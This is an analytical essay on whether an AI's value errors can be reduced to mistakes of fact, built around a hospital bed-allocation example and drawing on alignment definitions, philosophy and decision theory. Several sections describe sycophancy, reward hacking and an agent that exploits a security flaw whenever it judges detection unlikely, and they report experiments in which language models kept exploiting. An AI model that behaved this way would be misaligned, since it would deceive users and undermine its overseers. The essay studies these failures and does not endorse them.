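# Whether AI value errors reduce to competence errors about consequences

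## What is the difference between a value error and a competence error?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a value error is a failure that comes from what a system aims at. A competence error comes from a false prediction, missing knowledge or a lack of skill in a system whose aim is right. An AI that recommends a bad treatment may have misjudged a drug's side effects, or it may have aimed to keep the hospital bill low. Better information would fix the misjudgment, but it is much less clear whether it would fix the aim. The reduction claim is that every value error is ultimately a mistaken belief, which better knowledge would correct.

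The reduction claim matters to anyone who uses one AI to check another. The proposer is the AI system that produces a plan, and the evaluator is the AI system that judges it before anyone acts on it, as in Eric Drexler's open agency model. If the claim holds, a sufficiently well-informed evaluator can catch a bad aim by checking facts. Otherwise, an evaluator can confirm every forecast in a plan and still approve it when it serves the wrong end.

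Even for plain mistakes of fact, a second AI is a weaker check than it seems, because the evaluator may share the proposer's error and approve it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges go wrong together. Across ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21. By the usual formula for the worth of n correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), the ten judges' votes provided about as much information as 3.5 independent votes (10 / 2.89). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a better evaluator is not necessarily a more independent one.

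### The hospital example

Suppose a hospital has an AI that allocates beds. The AI gives each plan a score:

score = percentage cut in waiting time − w × expected extra deaths a year

The weight w is the number of percentage points of reduced waiting time that one extra death cancels out. The hospital's own weight is 20. Plan A cuts waits by 30 per cent and causes 4 extra deaths a year. Plan B cuts waits by 10 per cent and causes none. By the hospital's weight, A scores 30 − 80 = −50 and B scores 10, so B is clearly better. The AI still proposes A, and there are three possible explanations.

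| What went wrong | Weight on deaths | Deaths expected under A | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the hospital's own reckoning) | 20 | 4 | −50 | 10 |
| Belief error | 20 | 0.4 | 22 | 10 |
| Wrong priority | 2 | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| Misspecified goal | none | not in the score | 30 | 10 |

The kind of competence error that matters most here is a belief error, which is a false prediction about what a plan will cause. Wrong priorities and misspecified goals are both value errors. A goal with wrong priorities includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights. A misspecified goal omits or misstates something its designers care about.

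Real training produces goals with both defects. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to maximise a numerical signal, the reward function, and often settle for a proxy that is easier to measure than what they want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies for simulated tasks and sorted them into three types. In "misweighting", the proxy and the true reward contain the same considerations but differ on their relative importance, as in the hospital example of a wrong priority. The other two types are misspecified goals. One uses a different measure of the same idea, as when a traffic controller maximises average speed instead of minimising commute time. The other measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A proxy can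 also omit a consideration entirely. In the pandemic simulation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the trained policy keeps restrictions high when infection rates are low.

A value error is an error relative to somebody's goal, and studies of insulin dosing differ on which goal to use. Pan and colleagues treat a measure of the patient's health risk as the faulty proxy because it ignores the cost of treatment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead treats financial cost as the faulty proxy and health risk as the true goal. Neither choice is a mistake. In the hospital example, the standard is the hospital's goal, with its weight of 20. Comparing the AI with the hospital can't settle whether 20 is the right weight.

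### Means, ends and predictions

Philosophers have long separated what is valuable "for its own sake", in the phrase of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, from what is valuable because of something else. AI researchers usually speak of terminal values, for things an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental values, for things it values only because it expects them to lead to something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), tied the pair to the standard formula for a rational choice:

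expected utility of an action = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

The utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In Yudkowsky's example, someone's sister has pneumonia, and her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if given penicillin and 0.3 if not, so these are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding it. Penicillin has no value of its own in the utility function and is worth giving only because it makes her more likely to survive. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, with no change in what they ultimately care about.

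In the expected utility formula, a belief error is a mistake in the probabilities, and a value error is a mistake in the utilities. Instrumental values belong with the probabilities because they depend on beliefs about consequences, so a mistaken instrumental value is a mistake of fact, even if it looks like a bad priority from outside. For example, two people who both want less crime can disagree bitterly about banning guns because they predict different effects. Yudkowsky thought some other moral disputes were about the ends themselves.

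Hospital waiting times are a mixed case. The hospital presumably wants shorter waits mostly because sick people do better when they get a bed sooner. If waiting harmed nobody, a 30 per cent cut would be worth much less, and the proper exchange rate between waiting and deaths would change too. So even a number like w, which looks like pure value, can depend partly on predictions.

### Two definitions of alignment

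AI researchers mostly discuss value errors under the term "alignment", but definitions of alignment differ in how they classify the three hospital explanations.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he restated this under the more exact name "intent alignment". The definition concerns the AI's motive, not its knowledge. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because they were trying to please the employer. Learning more about the employer would make the assistant better at the job without making them more aligned.

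On this definition, the AI that expected 0.4 deaths is aligned and made a competence error. If the AI that used w = 2 was trying to apply the hospital's weight but misread the hospital's wishes, it also made a competence error, like the apple-buyer. If it gives deaths a weight of 2 whatever the hospital wants, it is misaligned. The same distinction applies to the missing deaths. Applying Christiano's test therefore requires knowing where the number came from. The test classifies some apparent value errors as competence errors because they rest on a false belief about what people want. An evaluator could check every mortality figure and still miss that belief, because it isn't a forecast of deaths.

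Christiano added that the term loses its meaning at very low capability. If a system cannot recognise or communicate with a person, it may not make sense to ask whether it is aligned with them. A bed-allocation program that only evaluates a formula is near that limit. It has no motive worth discussing, so if a technician typed 2 instead of 20, the error is the technician's.

Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, based the distinction on performance. In *What is the alignment problem?* Leike calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Any failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. The AI that used w = 2 has an alignment problem if it could have worked out and applied the hospital's weight, and so does the AI that ignored deaths it was able to count. The false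 forecast of 0.4 is a capability problem if it was the best the AI could do. But if the AI had the records and the skill to arrive at 4, Leike's definition makes even the false forecast an alignment problem.

The distinction therefore depends on whether a system could have done something it did not do, which is hard to establish. Leike compares this to a customer service representative who does not answer a question. The caller cannot tell whether the representative does not know the answer or has been told to withhold it.

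One way around the difficulty is to read the system's reasoning. *ConflictBench* (2026) tests how AI systems act when human interests conflict with their own or their task's. An AI judge reads the record of each failed attempt and attributes the failure to either insufficient capability or wrong values. A sincere rescue plan that fails through miscalculation counts as insufficient capability. Reasoning that puts future tasks above a life in immediate danger counts as wrong values, and so does writing out the rescue steps and then doing something unrelated. That last rule seems shaky, since a clumsy system could also fail to carry out its own plan. The method also assumes that the written reasoning accurately records how the system reached its choice.

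AI companies draw the boundary differently again. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), separates misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend, from mistakes, where it does not know. "Knowing" covers any cause of the harm that lies in the system or its training and that the system could in principle predict, even if it cannot put that cause into words. The hospital AI's forecast of 0.4 is a mistake if the hospital never gave it the mortality records, but misalignment if training rewarded optimistic forecasts, even though the AI in some sense believes the forecast. DeepMind's own example is a trading system that earns reward for profit and a penalty only when someone catches it at insider trading, so it may end up honestly believing that its trades are legitimate. OpenAI's published guidelines for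 model behaviour (2025) put a plain misunderstanding under "misaligned goals", as when a user asks for a tidy desktop and the assistant deletes all the files, though Christiano would call that assistant aligned but mistaken.

The broadest definition of misalignment in use removes the distinction between value errors and competence errors. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, call it Task Reliability. Under this definition, a system is misaligned insofar as its output falls short of the most competent output in any respect. All three hospital explanations then count as misalignment, and value errors are competence errors by definition, which doesn't help a hospital decide what to repair.

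The distinction matters because the two errors need different fixes. DeepMind's plan notes that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so making systems more capable is a large part of the fix. Jha and colleagues point out that for people who fear competent systems with bad goals, the same fix can make things worse, since a more capable system is also better at getting past oversight. In the hospital example, a better mortality model fixes the AI that expected 0.4 deaths but not the AI with w = 2, which already predicted the deaths correctly.

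### Are errors of motive the urgent ones?

Christiano thought that the problems his definition left out, such as moral and psychological errors by a well-meaning AI, were much less urgent than getting the motive right. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety for many years, disagreed. Dai accepted the split between motive and competence as a way to break up a large problem, but denied that it separates urgent problems from non-urgent ones. An AI that sincerely tries to help could give people power faster than their moral judgement can adapt, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Suppose the bed-allocation AI, in good faith, uses such an argument to convince the hospital's board that w should be 2. It then proposes Plan A with an accurate forecast, the right motive and the board's approval, and four people a year die because the argument was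 wrong.

Christiano agreed that a definition should not implicitly settle research priorities, said he should not have written the remark about urgency, and did not think it obvious that alignment comes first. He kept the definition because the problems seemed to him different in kind and worth discussing separately. His side's more substantive reply is that a well-motivated AI would see that it ought to help people understand their own values, and would avoid drastic, irreversible actions in the meantime. Dai answered that "irreversible" presupposes values. No action can be undone in every respect, so the AI has to judge which changes matter, and an AI with very little idea of what matters could count almost anything as irreversible.

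Dai's argument seems stronger in this exchange, at least for reviewing plans. Good motives make an AI willing to be careful, but it also needs some competence about values to know where care is needed. Dai raised the point again in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a 2025 list of neglected problems that includes the need for philosophical competence in AI to avoid catastrophic philosophical errors. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* discusses whether that competence will lag behind AI's skill at coding, mathematics and science.

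### Three forms of the reduction claim

People who suggest that value errors are "really" mistakes about consequences can mean three things of very different strength.

The weak form is that some apparent value errors are belief errors. This is hard to deny once we consider instrumental values. An AI might use a weight of w = 2 because it believes that nearly all the extra deaths are of patients who would have died within days under any plan. Correcting that belief would raise the weight.

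In its descriptive form, the claim is that every value error can be redescribed as a belief error. A redescription explains the same choices with a different pair of beliefs and values. In the hospital table, for example, the AI with the false forecast and the AI with the wrong weight both give Plan A a score of 22. The weight and the death forecast affect the score only through their product, so an AI that divides every death forecast by ten will rank every possible plan exactly as an AI that gives deaths a tenth of the weight does. Likewise, an AI that leaves deaths out of its score ranks plans as if it believed that no plan ever kills anyone. An evaluator that sees only which plans the proposer prefers cannot distinguish the value error from the matching belief error.

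The strong form, which is the reduction claim proper, holds that better knowledge would correct every value error. It does not follow from the descriptive form. If each AI is given the true figure of 4 deaths, the one with the false forecast rescores Plan A at −50 and switches to B. The one with w = 2 already had that figure, so it still scores A at 22 and proposes it again, and the one whose goal leaves deaths out still scores A at 30. The strong form holds only if some further fact, about how much a death matters rather than how many people die, would change those two systems' choices as well. David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions, would have said that no fact could do this alone.

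## Which wrong priorities are really mistakes of fact?

Facts can still change what someone wants. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume allowed that a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, is unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if it leads a person to choose means that will not achieve their end. For example, someone may long for a piece of fruit because they expect it to taste excellent, then stop wanting it once a friend convinces them that it won't.

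A mistake of fact could explain why a hospital AI gives deaths too little weight. It may put waiting times first because it believes a regulator will close the hospital over long queues, when no such regulator exists. Or it may cut waits because it believes this will improve patients' health, when these patients would do just as well if they waited another week. In both cases, correcting the belief removes the reason for the priority.

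Hume thought that a passion could not be called unreasonable outside these two cases. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". He argued that a judgement can be false because it represents the world, but a passion, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, represents nothing. Even when a passion rests on a false belief, only the belief is strictly unreasonable. Hume therefore accepted the weak form of the reduction claim and rejected the strong one.

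Hume was probably too optimistic when he wrote that passions yield "without any opposition" the moment we see that a supposition is false. The philosopher John Dewey noticed that habits often continue after the reasons for them are gone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, a society stops eating a food because a disaster once followed a meal of it, and still avoids the food long after everyone has forgotten why. In the same way, a trained AI that had learned to treat a means as an end could keep a priority that began as a mistake of fact, even after the mistake was corrected.

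### Sen's basic and non-basic judgements

In a 1967 essay, the economist Amartya Sen proposed a test for whether a priority rests on a factual belief. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004) quotes it at length in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*. Under Sen's test, a value judgement is basic for a person if no conceivable change in their factual assumptions would make them revise it, and non-basic otherwise. For example, someone may believe that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. If they would withdraw that judgement on learning that the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer, it is non-basic.

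One non-basic judgement often rests on another. A person may think the government should not let the money supply grow faster than output, because they expect inflation to follow. If somebody proves that expectation wrong, the person can fall back on the judgement that governments should do nothing that leads to inflation. That judgement may also depend on beliefs about the harm inflation does.

Sen denied that anyone could show that this process had ended at a basic judgement. People cannot settle the question by reporting that their own judgement is basic, because nobody has considered every conceivable set of facts. A single hypothetical case that changes a person's mind proves the judgement non-basic, but no number of cases that fail to do so can prove it basic, because the next one might. Sen was answering the economist Lionel Robbins, who had written that a disagreement about ends is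 "a case of thy blood or mine" and gave the morality of charging interest as an example. Sen saw no reason to assume that either side's view of interest was basic.

The hospital AI's weight can be put to the same test. Suppose the hospital got its weight of 20 from a calculation. An extra death costs patients 10 years of healthy life on average, and a one-point cut in waiting gains them half a year in total, so a death cancels out 10 / 0.5 = 20 points. An AI that cared about healthy life in just the same way could still arrive at w = 2 through either of two false beliefs:

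| | Healthy years lost per death | Healthy years gained per point of waiting | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| AI that underrates the loss from a death | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| AI that overrates short waits | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Both AIs have a wrong priority that is really a mistake of fact. Given the right figure, each would return to w = 20 and choose Plan B. But the evaluator has to correct the belief that each AI got wrong. If it checks only how long the patients who die would otherwise have lived, it will correct the AI that got this wrong and miss the one that overrates short waits.

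Sen's test is of limited use here because it concerns conceivable facts, whereas the reduction claim concerns true ones. An AI that cares only about the hospital's budget might set w at 2 because each extra death costs the hospital £20,000 in legal claims and each point off waiting saves it £10,000. It would raise w to 20 if claims averaged £200,000, so the weight is non-basic by Sen's definition. But claims do average £20,000, and the AI knows this. Its weight is still wrong, even though it responds to facts, because the AI's value error is caring only about money.

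Putnam warns that it is risky to assume facts are irrelevant to a value dispute. That is a good reason to look for a mistaken belief behind a bad priority, but it does not guarantee that there is one.

### Friedman on policy disagreements

If the economist Milton Friedman was right, wrong priorities among people usually come from mistakes of fact. In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, he judged that disinterested citizens in the West disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences. His main example was the minimum wage. Both sides want everyone to earn a living wage, but supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise low earnings without putting many people out of work, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty by destroying jobs. Friedman thought much the same of disputes over trade unions, tariffs and price controls,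 and expected better economics to settle many of them.

Friedman called this an empirical judgement that evidence could overturn, and some later evidence is against it. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading research universities. They asked about policy proposals, numerical estimates of the relevant economic quantities, and values, such as how to trade efficiency against equality. The economists' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates. In the working paper, Fuchs and Krueger add that individual estimates usually varied widely, so factual disagreement could have explained the policy differences, but values still explained more.

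Health economists fit Friedman's account even less well. Economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *On Policy, Fact Experts Ignore Facts* quotes a survey in which they largely agreed about what determines health and health spending but disagreed sharply about policy. Their few factual disagreements did not seem to explain any of the policy differences.

A defender of Friedman could reply that the answers to the values questions may be non-basic. An economist may favour individual over social responsibility, for example, because they expect generous benefits to discourage work. The surveys can't rule that out, and if Sen is right, no survey could. But they do count against Friedman's practical hope, since experts who agreed on the main facts of their field still disagreed on policy. Friedman also admitted that people are tempted to bend their factual conclusions to fit their values, so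 some differences in predictions may result from differences in values.

The minimum-wage example also starts from a shared aim, but a hospital reviewing an AI's plan doesn't know whether the AI shares its aim.

### Dewey on testing ends by their consequences

Dewey treated ends as open to experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw a value judgement as a kind of prediction, roughly "try it, you'll like it", which people test by acting on it or by imagining in detail what would happen if they did. Suppose a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor and a fall would injure her badly. Considering the means changes her view of the end, and she decides that she doesn't want to get to the lake so much after all.

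Dewey applied this to priorities too. A man buying a suit usually cares more about durability and price than about style, but he gives style more weight if the suit is for interviews for a much better-paid job. Dewey thought people cannot know how much weight a quality deserves until they see it alongside the other qualities in a real choice. A hospital board that picked 20 in the abstract might pick another number when considering Plan A and its four deaths.

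The difficulty is that judging consequences requires values. The walker gives up on the lake because she already fears injury. Dewey conceded that deliberation always stops at something the person simply holds dear, though he added that they can question that attachment another time.

This concession is serious for a system with bad values. Suppose the AI with w = 2 runs Plan A for a year, and the waits and deaths turn out just as it predicted. When the AI and the hospital test their priorities against these consequences, the AI finds nothing wrong, but the hospital judges the year a failure by its own weight. Further reflection would help the AI only if the deaths damaged something else it cared about. Dewey's method can correct a priority that clashes with an agent's other values, but it can't correct a set of bad values that fit together.

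### False models that confirm themselves

Even a priority that rests on a false belief can survive any amount of evidence. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain two familiar failures of AI systems, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and strategic deception. The paper borrows a framework from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo for agents that choose sensibly given a false picture of the world. Such an agent can represent only a limited set of models. It acts, observes the results, adopts the model in its set that best fits them, and then takes the best action according to that model. A behaviour is stable when it produces data that lead the agent back to the same behaviour.

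In the sycophancy model, a user states something false, and the chatbot either agrees or corrects them. The user then approves or does not, and the chatbot's only objective is approval. It falsely assumes that the more likely agreement is to win approval, the less likely correction is. If it assigns probability θ to winning approval by agreeing, it must assign 1 − θ to winning approval by correcting, so it cannot represent a user who usually approves of both.

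Suppose that users in fact approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of correction 80 per cent of the time, so that honesty pays better. A chatbot that starts out agreeing sees 60 per cent approval, and the model that fits best has θ = 0.6. On that model, a correction would win approval only 40 per cent of the time. The chatbot therefore keeps agreeing, gets more of the same data and never discovers the 80 per cent. If it had started out correcting people, it would have seen 80 per cent approval, put agreement at 20 per cent and stayed honest. For a chatbot that does some of each, the best-fitting belief is:

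θ = (share of agreeing × 0.6) + (share of correcting × 0.2)

The 0.2 is the rate at which corrections fail to win approval. Whenever the chatbot agrees more than 75 per cent of the time, θ is above one half and agreement looks better.

Other approval rates produce different patterns. The table below applies Xu and colleagues' theorems to five pairs of rates and compares the chatbot that has the false model with one that has the true rates.

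| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Chatbot with the false model | Chatbot that knows the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 60% | 80% | Settles on either, depending on its start | Corrects |
| 30% | 40% | Switches back and forth | Corrects |
| 80% | 60% | Settles on either, depending on its start | Agrees |
| 80% | 30% | Agrees | Agrees |

The chatbot switches between agreeing and correcting because each action gets less approval than it expected. When it agrees, it gets 30 per cent approval and concludes that correcting would get 70. It then tries correcting, gets 40 per cent and concludes that agreeing would get 60.

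In the deception model, an agent can report a security flaw honestly for 10 points or exploit it, which earns 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if security catches it. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the chance of detection is below (100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45. The agent's estimate of that chance can move only within a fixed range. If the whole range lies below 0.45, the agent always exploits, however often security catches it, because its estimate can't rise above the top of the range. If the whole range lies above 0.45, it always reports. An agent whose range includes 0.45 may stay honest only because it never tries the exploit and so never learns the real risk.

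### What six language models did

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Before each choice, they gave the model a record of its last ten choices and their results. This record stood in for learning, since they did no further training.

In the sycophancy experiment, the user asserted falsehoods, such as that the earth is flat. The prompt told the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to choose between agreeing and correcting. The researchers tested 100 combinations of approval rates for agreement and correction, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each combination. The results broadly matched the theory. When approval was high for correction and low for agreement, the rate of sycophancy at the end of a run was typically close to zero. When the rates were reversed, it was nearly total. Results varied widely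 from run to run when both rates were high, and the models switched between agreeing and correcting most often when both were low.

The deception experiment used payoffs of 100, −100 and 10, with the true chance of detection set at eleven levels from 0 to 1. Three prompts shaped the models' beliefs about this risk. With the overconfident prompt, the models kept exploiting almost every time, even when security was certain to catch them. With the pessimistic prompt, they almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. The third prompt told them to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 0.10 and 0.60. With this prompt, they exploited less as the risk rose, but often did not stop when it passed 0.45. Their short memory may be part of the reason, since after ten honest rounds the record no longer held evidence about the danger.

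The wording of the prompts makes the deception results weaker support for the theory. The overconfident prompt put the risk below 10 per cent and included the instruction to "rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that ignored its failures was following instructions, so the experiment hardly shows that evidence could not have changed its belief. The pessimistic prompt put the risk above 90 per cent but also supplied a value by making safety the model's "highest priority". A model might report the flaw because it expected to be caught or because it put safety first, and its choices in the game are the same in both cases. The sycophancy experiment is cleaner because its prompt supplied no belief about which answer users preferred.

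### Why knowing the facts may not be enough

Xu and colleagues attribute both failures to a false model of the world, which would make them belief errors. Their mathematics only partly supports this, because it sets the agent's goal by assumption. The chatbot's only goal is approval. When correcting users wins more approval, an accurate model of the approval rates makes the chatbot honest. When agreeing wins more, as in the fourth row of the table, an accurate model makes it sycophantic, although with the false model it might have stayed honest. Developers who want true answers have given this chatbot a misspecified goal, and teaching it the true approval rates won't correct that.

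Even when the failure is a belief error, more evidence of the same kind may not correct it. The chatbot that settles on agreeing needs a set of models in which honesty and agreement can both be popular, because otherwise it cannot represent the truth. It also needs to try correcting people to get any data on corrections.

A hospital AI could be misled in a similar way. Suppose that Plan A sends patients home early, that some of them die there, and that the AI's records count only deaths on the wards. Each year of Plan A would then seem to support the AI's forecast of 0.4 extra deaths. An evaluator with access to the civil death register could find the mistake, but one that learned from the same ward records would make the same mistake and approve the plan.

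Xu and colleagues propose shaping what an agent is able to believe, so that it can never think deception is safe. In their model this works whatever the true risk is, but it doesn't change the agent's values. An agent might report the flaw only because it overestimates the chance of detection. If the true chance is 10 per cent, exploiting the flaw is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points on average, against 10 for honesty. If an evaluator corrected this agent's forecast and the agent accepted the correction, it would start to deceive.

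## Can every wrong goal be redescribed as a wrong belief?

Every wrong goal can be redescribed as a wrong belief if the set of choices is fixed. In the hospital example, the AI with the wrong weight (w = 2, expecting 4 deaths) and the AI with the false forecast (w = 20, expecting 0.4) both score Plan A at 22, so the proposal alone is not enough to tell which AI made it.

The figures in that example match by design, but any list of choices by an AI with bad aims can also be explained by giving the AI the hospital's goal and different beliefs. The hospital prefers some outcomes to others, so an AI with exactly its goal would make all the same choices if it believed, each time, that the plan it picked would bring about a particular outcome the hospital likes and that every other plan would bring about one the hospital dislikes. These beliefs may be absurd, but they are consistent with every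 choice on the list.

An argument that permits absurd beliefs proves little about real agents. Decision theorists have found subtler redescriptions in which both the beliefs and the values are coherent, and these are harder to dismiss.

### Why bets do not reveal beliefs

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who shaped the modern theory of choice under uncertainty, hoped to infer people's beliefs from their choices. Someone who is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains tomorrow and winning £10 if it doesn't presumably thinks the chance of rain is one half. Savage proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, a single set of probabilities explains them. But Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that the probabilities are unique only if £10 is worth the same to the person whether or not it rains, and no choice can confirm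 that it is.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year, and money would be worth more to her if he did, because they could enjoy it together. If it would be worth three times as much, a bet that pays a pound if he recovers is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to her, and a bet that pays a pound if he doesn't is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. She would make the same bets as someone who values money equally in both cases and puts the chance of recovery at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25 per cent.

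The statisticians Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, whom Baccelli follows here, described the problem in general terms in 1990. Write p(s) for the probability that an agent gives to a state of the world s, and U for the utility of what happens in that state. Replace p with other probabilities q, and make up for the change by multiplying the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s):

sum over states of p(s) × U = sum over states of q(s) × [p(s)/q(s) × U]

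The q's cancel, so every plan keeps its score. The only restriction is that q must be nonzero for every state where p is nonzero.

To apply this to the hospital, suppose Plan A's 4 expected deaths come from a 10 per cent chance of a severe flu winter, in which 40 extra patients would die. For the AI with w = 2, Plan A is worth 30 − 80 = −50 in a severe winter and 30 in a mild one. If we lower the chance of a severe winter to 1 per cent, we multiply utilities in a severe winter by 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 and those in a mild winter by 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91.

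| | Chance of a severe winter | Plan A (severe / mild) | Plan B (severe / mild) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with w = 2 | 10% | −50 / 30 | 10 / 10 | 22 | 10 |
| The same AI, redescribed | 1% | −500 / 27.3 | 100 / 9.1 | 22 | 10 |

The redescribed AI is seriously mistaken about a fact, but it still doesn't have the hospital's values. In a severe winter it counts each death as 20 points, but it also gives each percentage point of waiting ten times its usual weight, so it would still accept a death to cut waiting by 2 percentage points. This kind of redescription can change how much a whole state of the world matters, but not how the AI trades deaths against waiting within that state. To give the AI the hospital's weight of 20, we have to change its beliefs about what the plans do, as the forecast of 0.4 deaths did.

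Financial traders use the same freedom when they price options with "risk-neutral" probabilities. These probabilities typically make a crash look more likely than people believe it is, which lets traders treat a dollar in a crash as worth no more than any other dollar.

The redescribed AI looks suspicious because its values change with the weather, which might be a reason to prefer a description that keeps utilities constant from state to state. But more than one description can pass this test, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed with an example about dollars and yen. Suppose a trader thinks the dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, and she can change money freely at whatever rate occurs. She is indifferent among three bets, each of which pays one dollar if a different one of these rates occurs. If a dollar is worth the same to her at every rate, she must think the three rates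 equally likely.

An observer who deals in yen, however, sees that the trader would rather win a yen when the rate is 100. A yen buys 1 cent at that rate, but only 0.8 cents at the next and about 0.67 cents at the last.

| Yen to the dollar | Probability if a dollar has constant value | Value of a yen, in cents | Probability if a yen has constant value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | 1.00 | .4054 |
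| 125 | 1/3 | 0.80 | .3243 |
| 150 | 1/3 | 0.67 | .2703 |

The right-hand column comes from multiplying each probability of 1/3 by the value of a yen and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Each description keeps the value of money constant in a different currency, and we can't tell from her bets which currency to use. Savage admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but he kept his theory because he had no better one.

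### The Jeffrey-Bolker rotation

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker modeled an agent that ranks events, including its own actions, by how much it would welcome them, rather than ranking bets. In this setting, probability and value can mix in a way that decision theorists call the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

Suppose a traveller must choose between a left and a right path without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (value 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). Each of the four combinations of world and path has a probability of 25 per cent. Going left has an expected value of (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25, and going right has −0.25, so she goes left.

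Now plot each event as a point, with its probability P on the horizontal axis and its probability times its value V on the vertical axis. The slope of the line from the origin to the point is the event's value. If we rotate the whole picture anticlockwise by an angle θ, every slope increases (the negative ones move towards zero or above it) but the slopes keep their order, so the traveller's preferences are the same as before. The coordinates, however, have changed:

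new probability = P × (cos θ − V × sin θ)

new value = (V × cos θ + sin θ) / (cos θ − V × sin θ)

The table shows a rotation of 30 degrees, with the new probabilities rescaled to add up to 100 per cent.

| Event | Probability | Value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, goes left | 25% | 1 | 11% | 3.73 |
| Left World, goes right | 25% | −1 | 39% | −0.27 |
| Right World, goes left | 25% | −0.5 | 32% | 0.06 |
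| Right World, goes right | 25% | 0.5 | 18% | 1.51 |

Going left now has an expected value of 0.97 and going right has 0.29, so she still goes left. But she has become more pessimistic and values good outcomes more highly. She also now believes, strangely, that going left is a sign of being in Right World (75 per cent) and going right is a sign of being in Left World (69 per cent).

The rotation allows less freedom than state-dependent utility. In this example, a turn of 45 degrees would reduce the probability of reaching the golden city to zero, and a larger turn would make it negative. Savage's theory rules out the rotation because it treats the state of the world as independent of what the agent does. Still, the traveller example shows that even an agent's ranking of everything that could happen to it may not determine how much of that ranking comes from belief and how much from value.

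### Any behaviour fits any goal

Computer scientists meet the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that used this method to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But recommending good routes doesn't require knowing why people avoid a road.

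That "why" often can't be determined. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of such models of travel, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of a traveller's beliefs and constraints if the data leave out something relevant. For example, if a driver avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed, the model may represent her mistaken belief as a dislike of bridges.

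*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even unlimited data on a perfectly rational agent are consistent with many reward functions. For example, a hospital AI might get 5 extra points whenever it admits a patient and lose them when the patient leaves. Ignoring any discount for delay, the points cancel out and the AI behaves as it would without them. An observer could not tell whether it valued admissions for their own sake.

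In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the ambiguity is total if the agent may be irrational. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's reasoning and biases. Their theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

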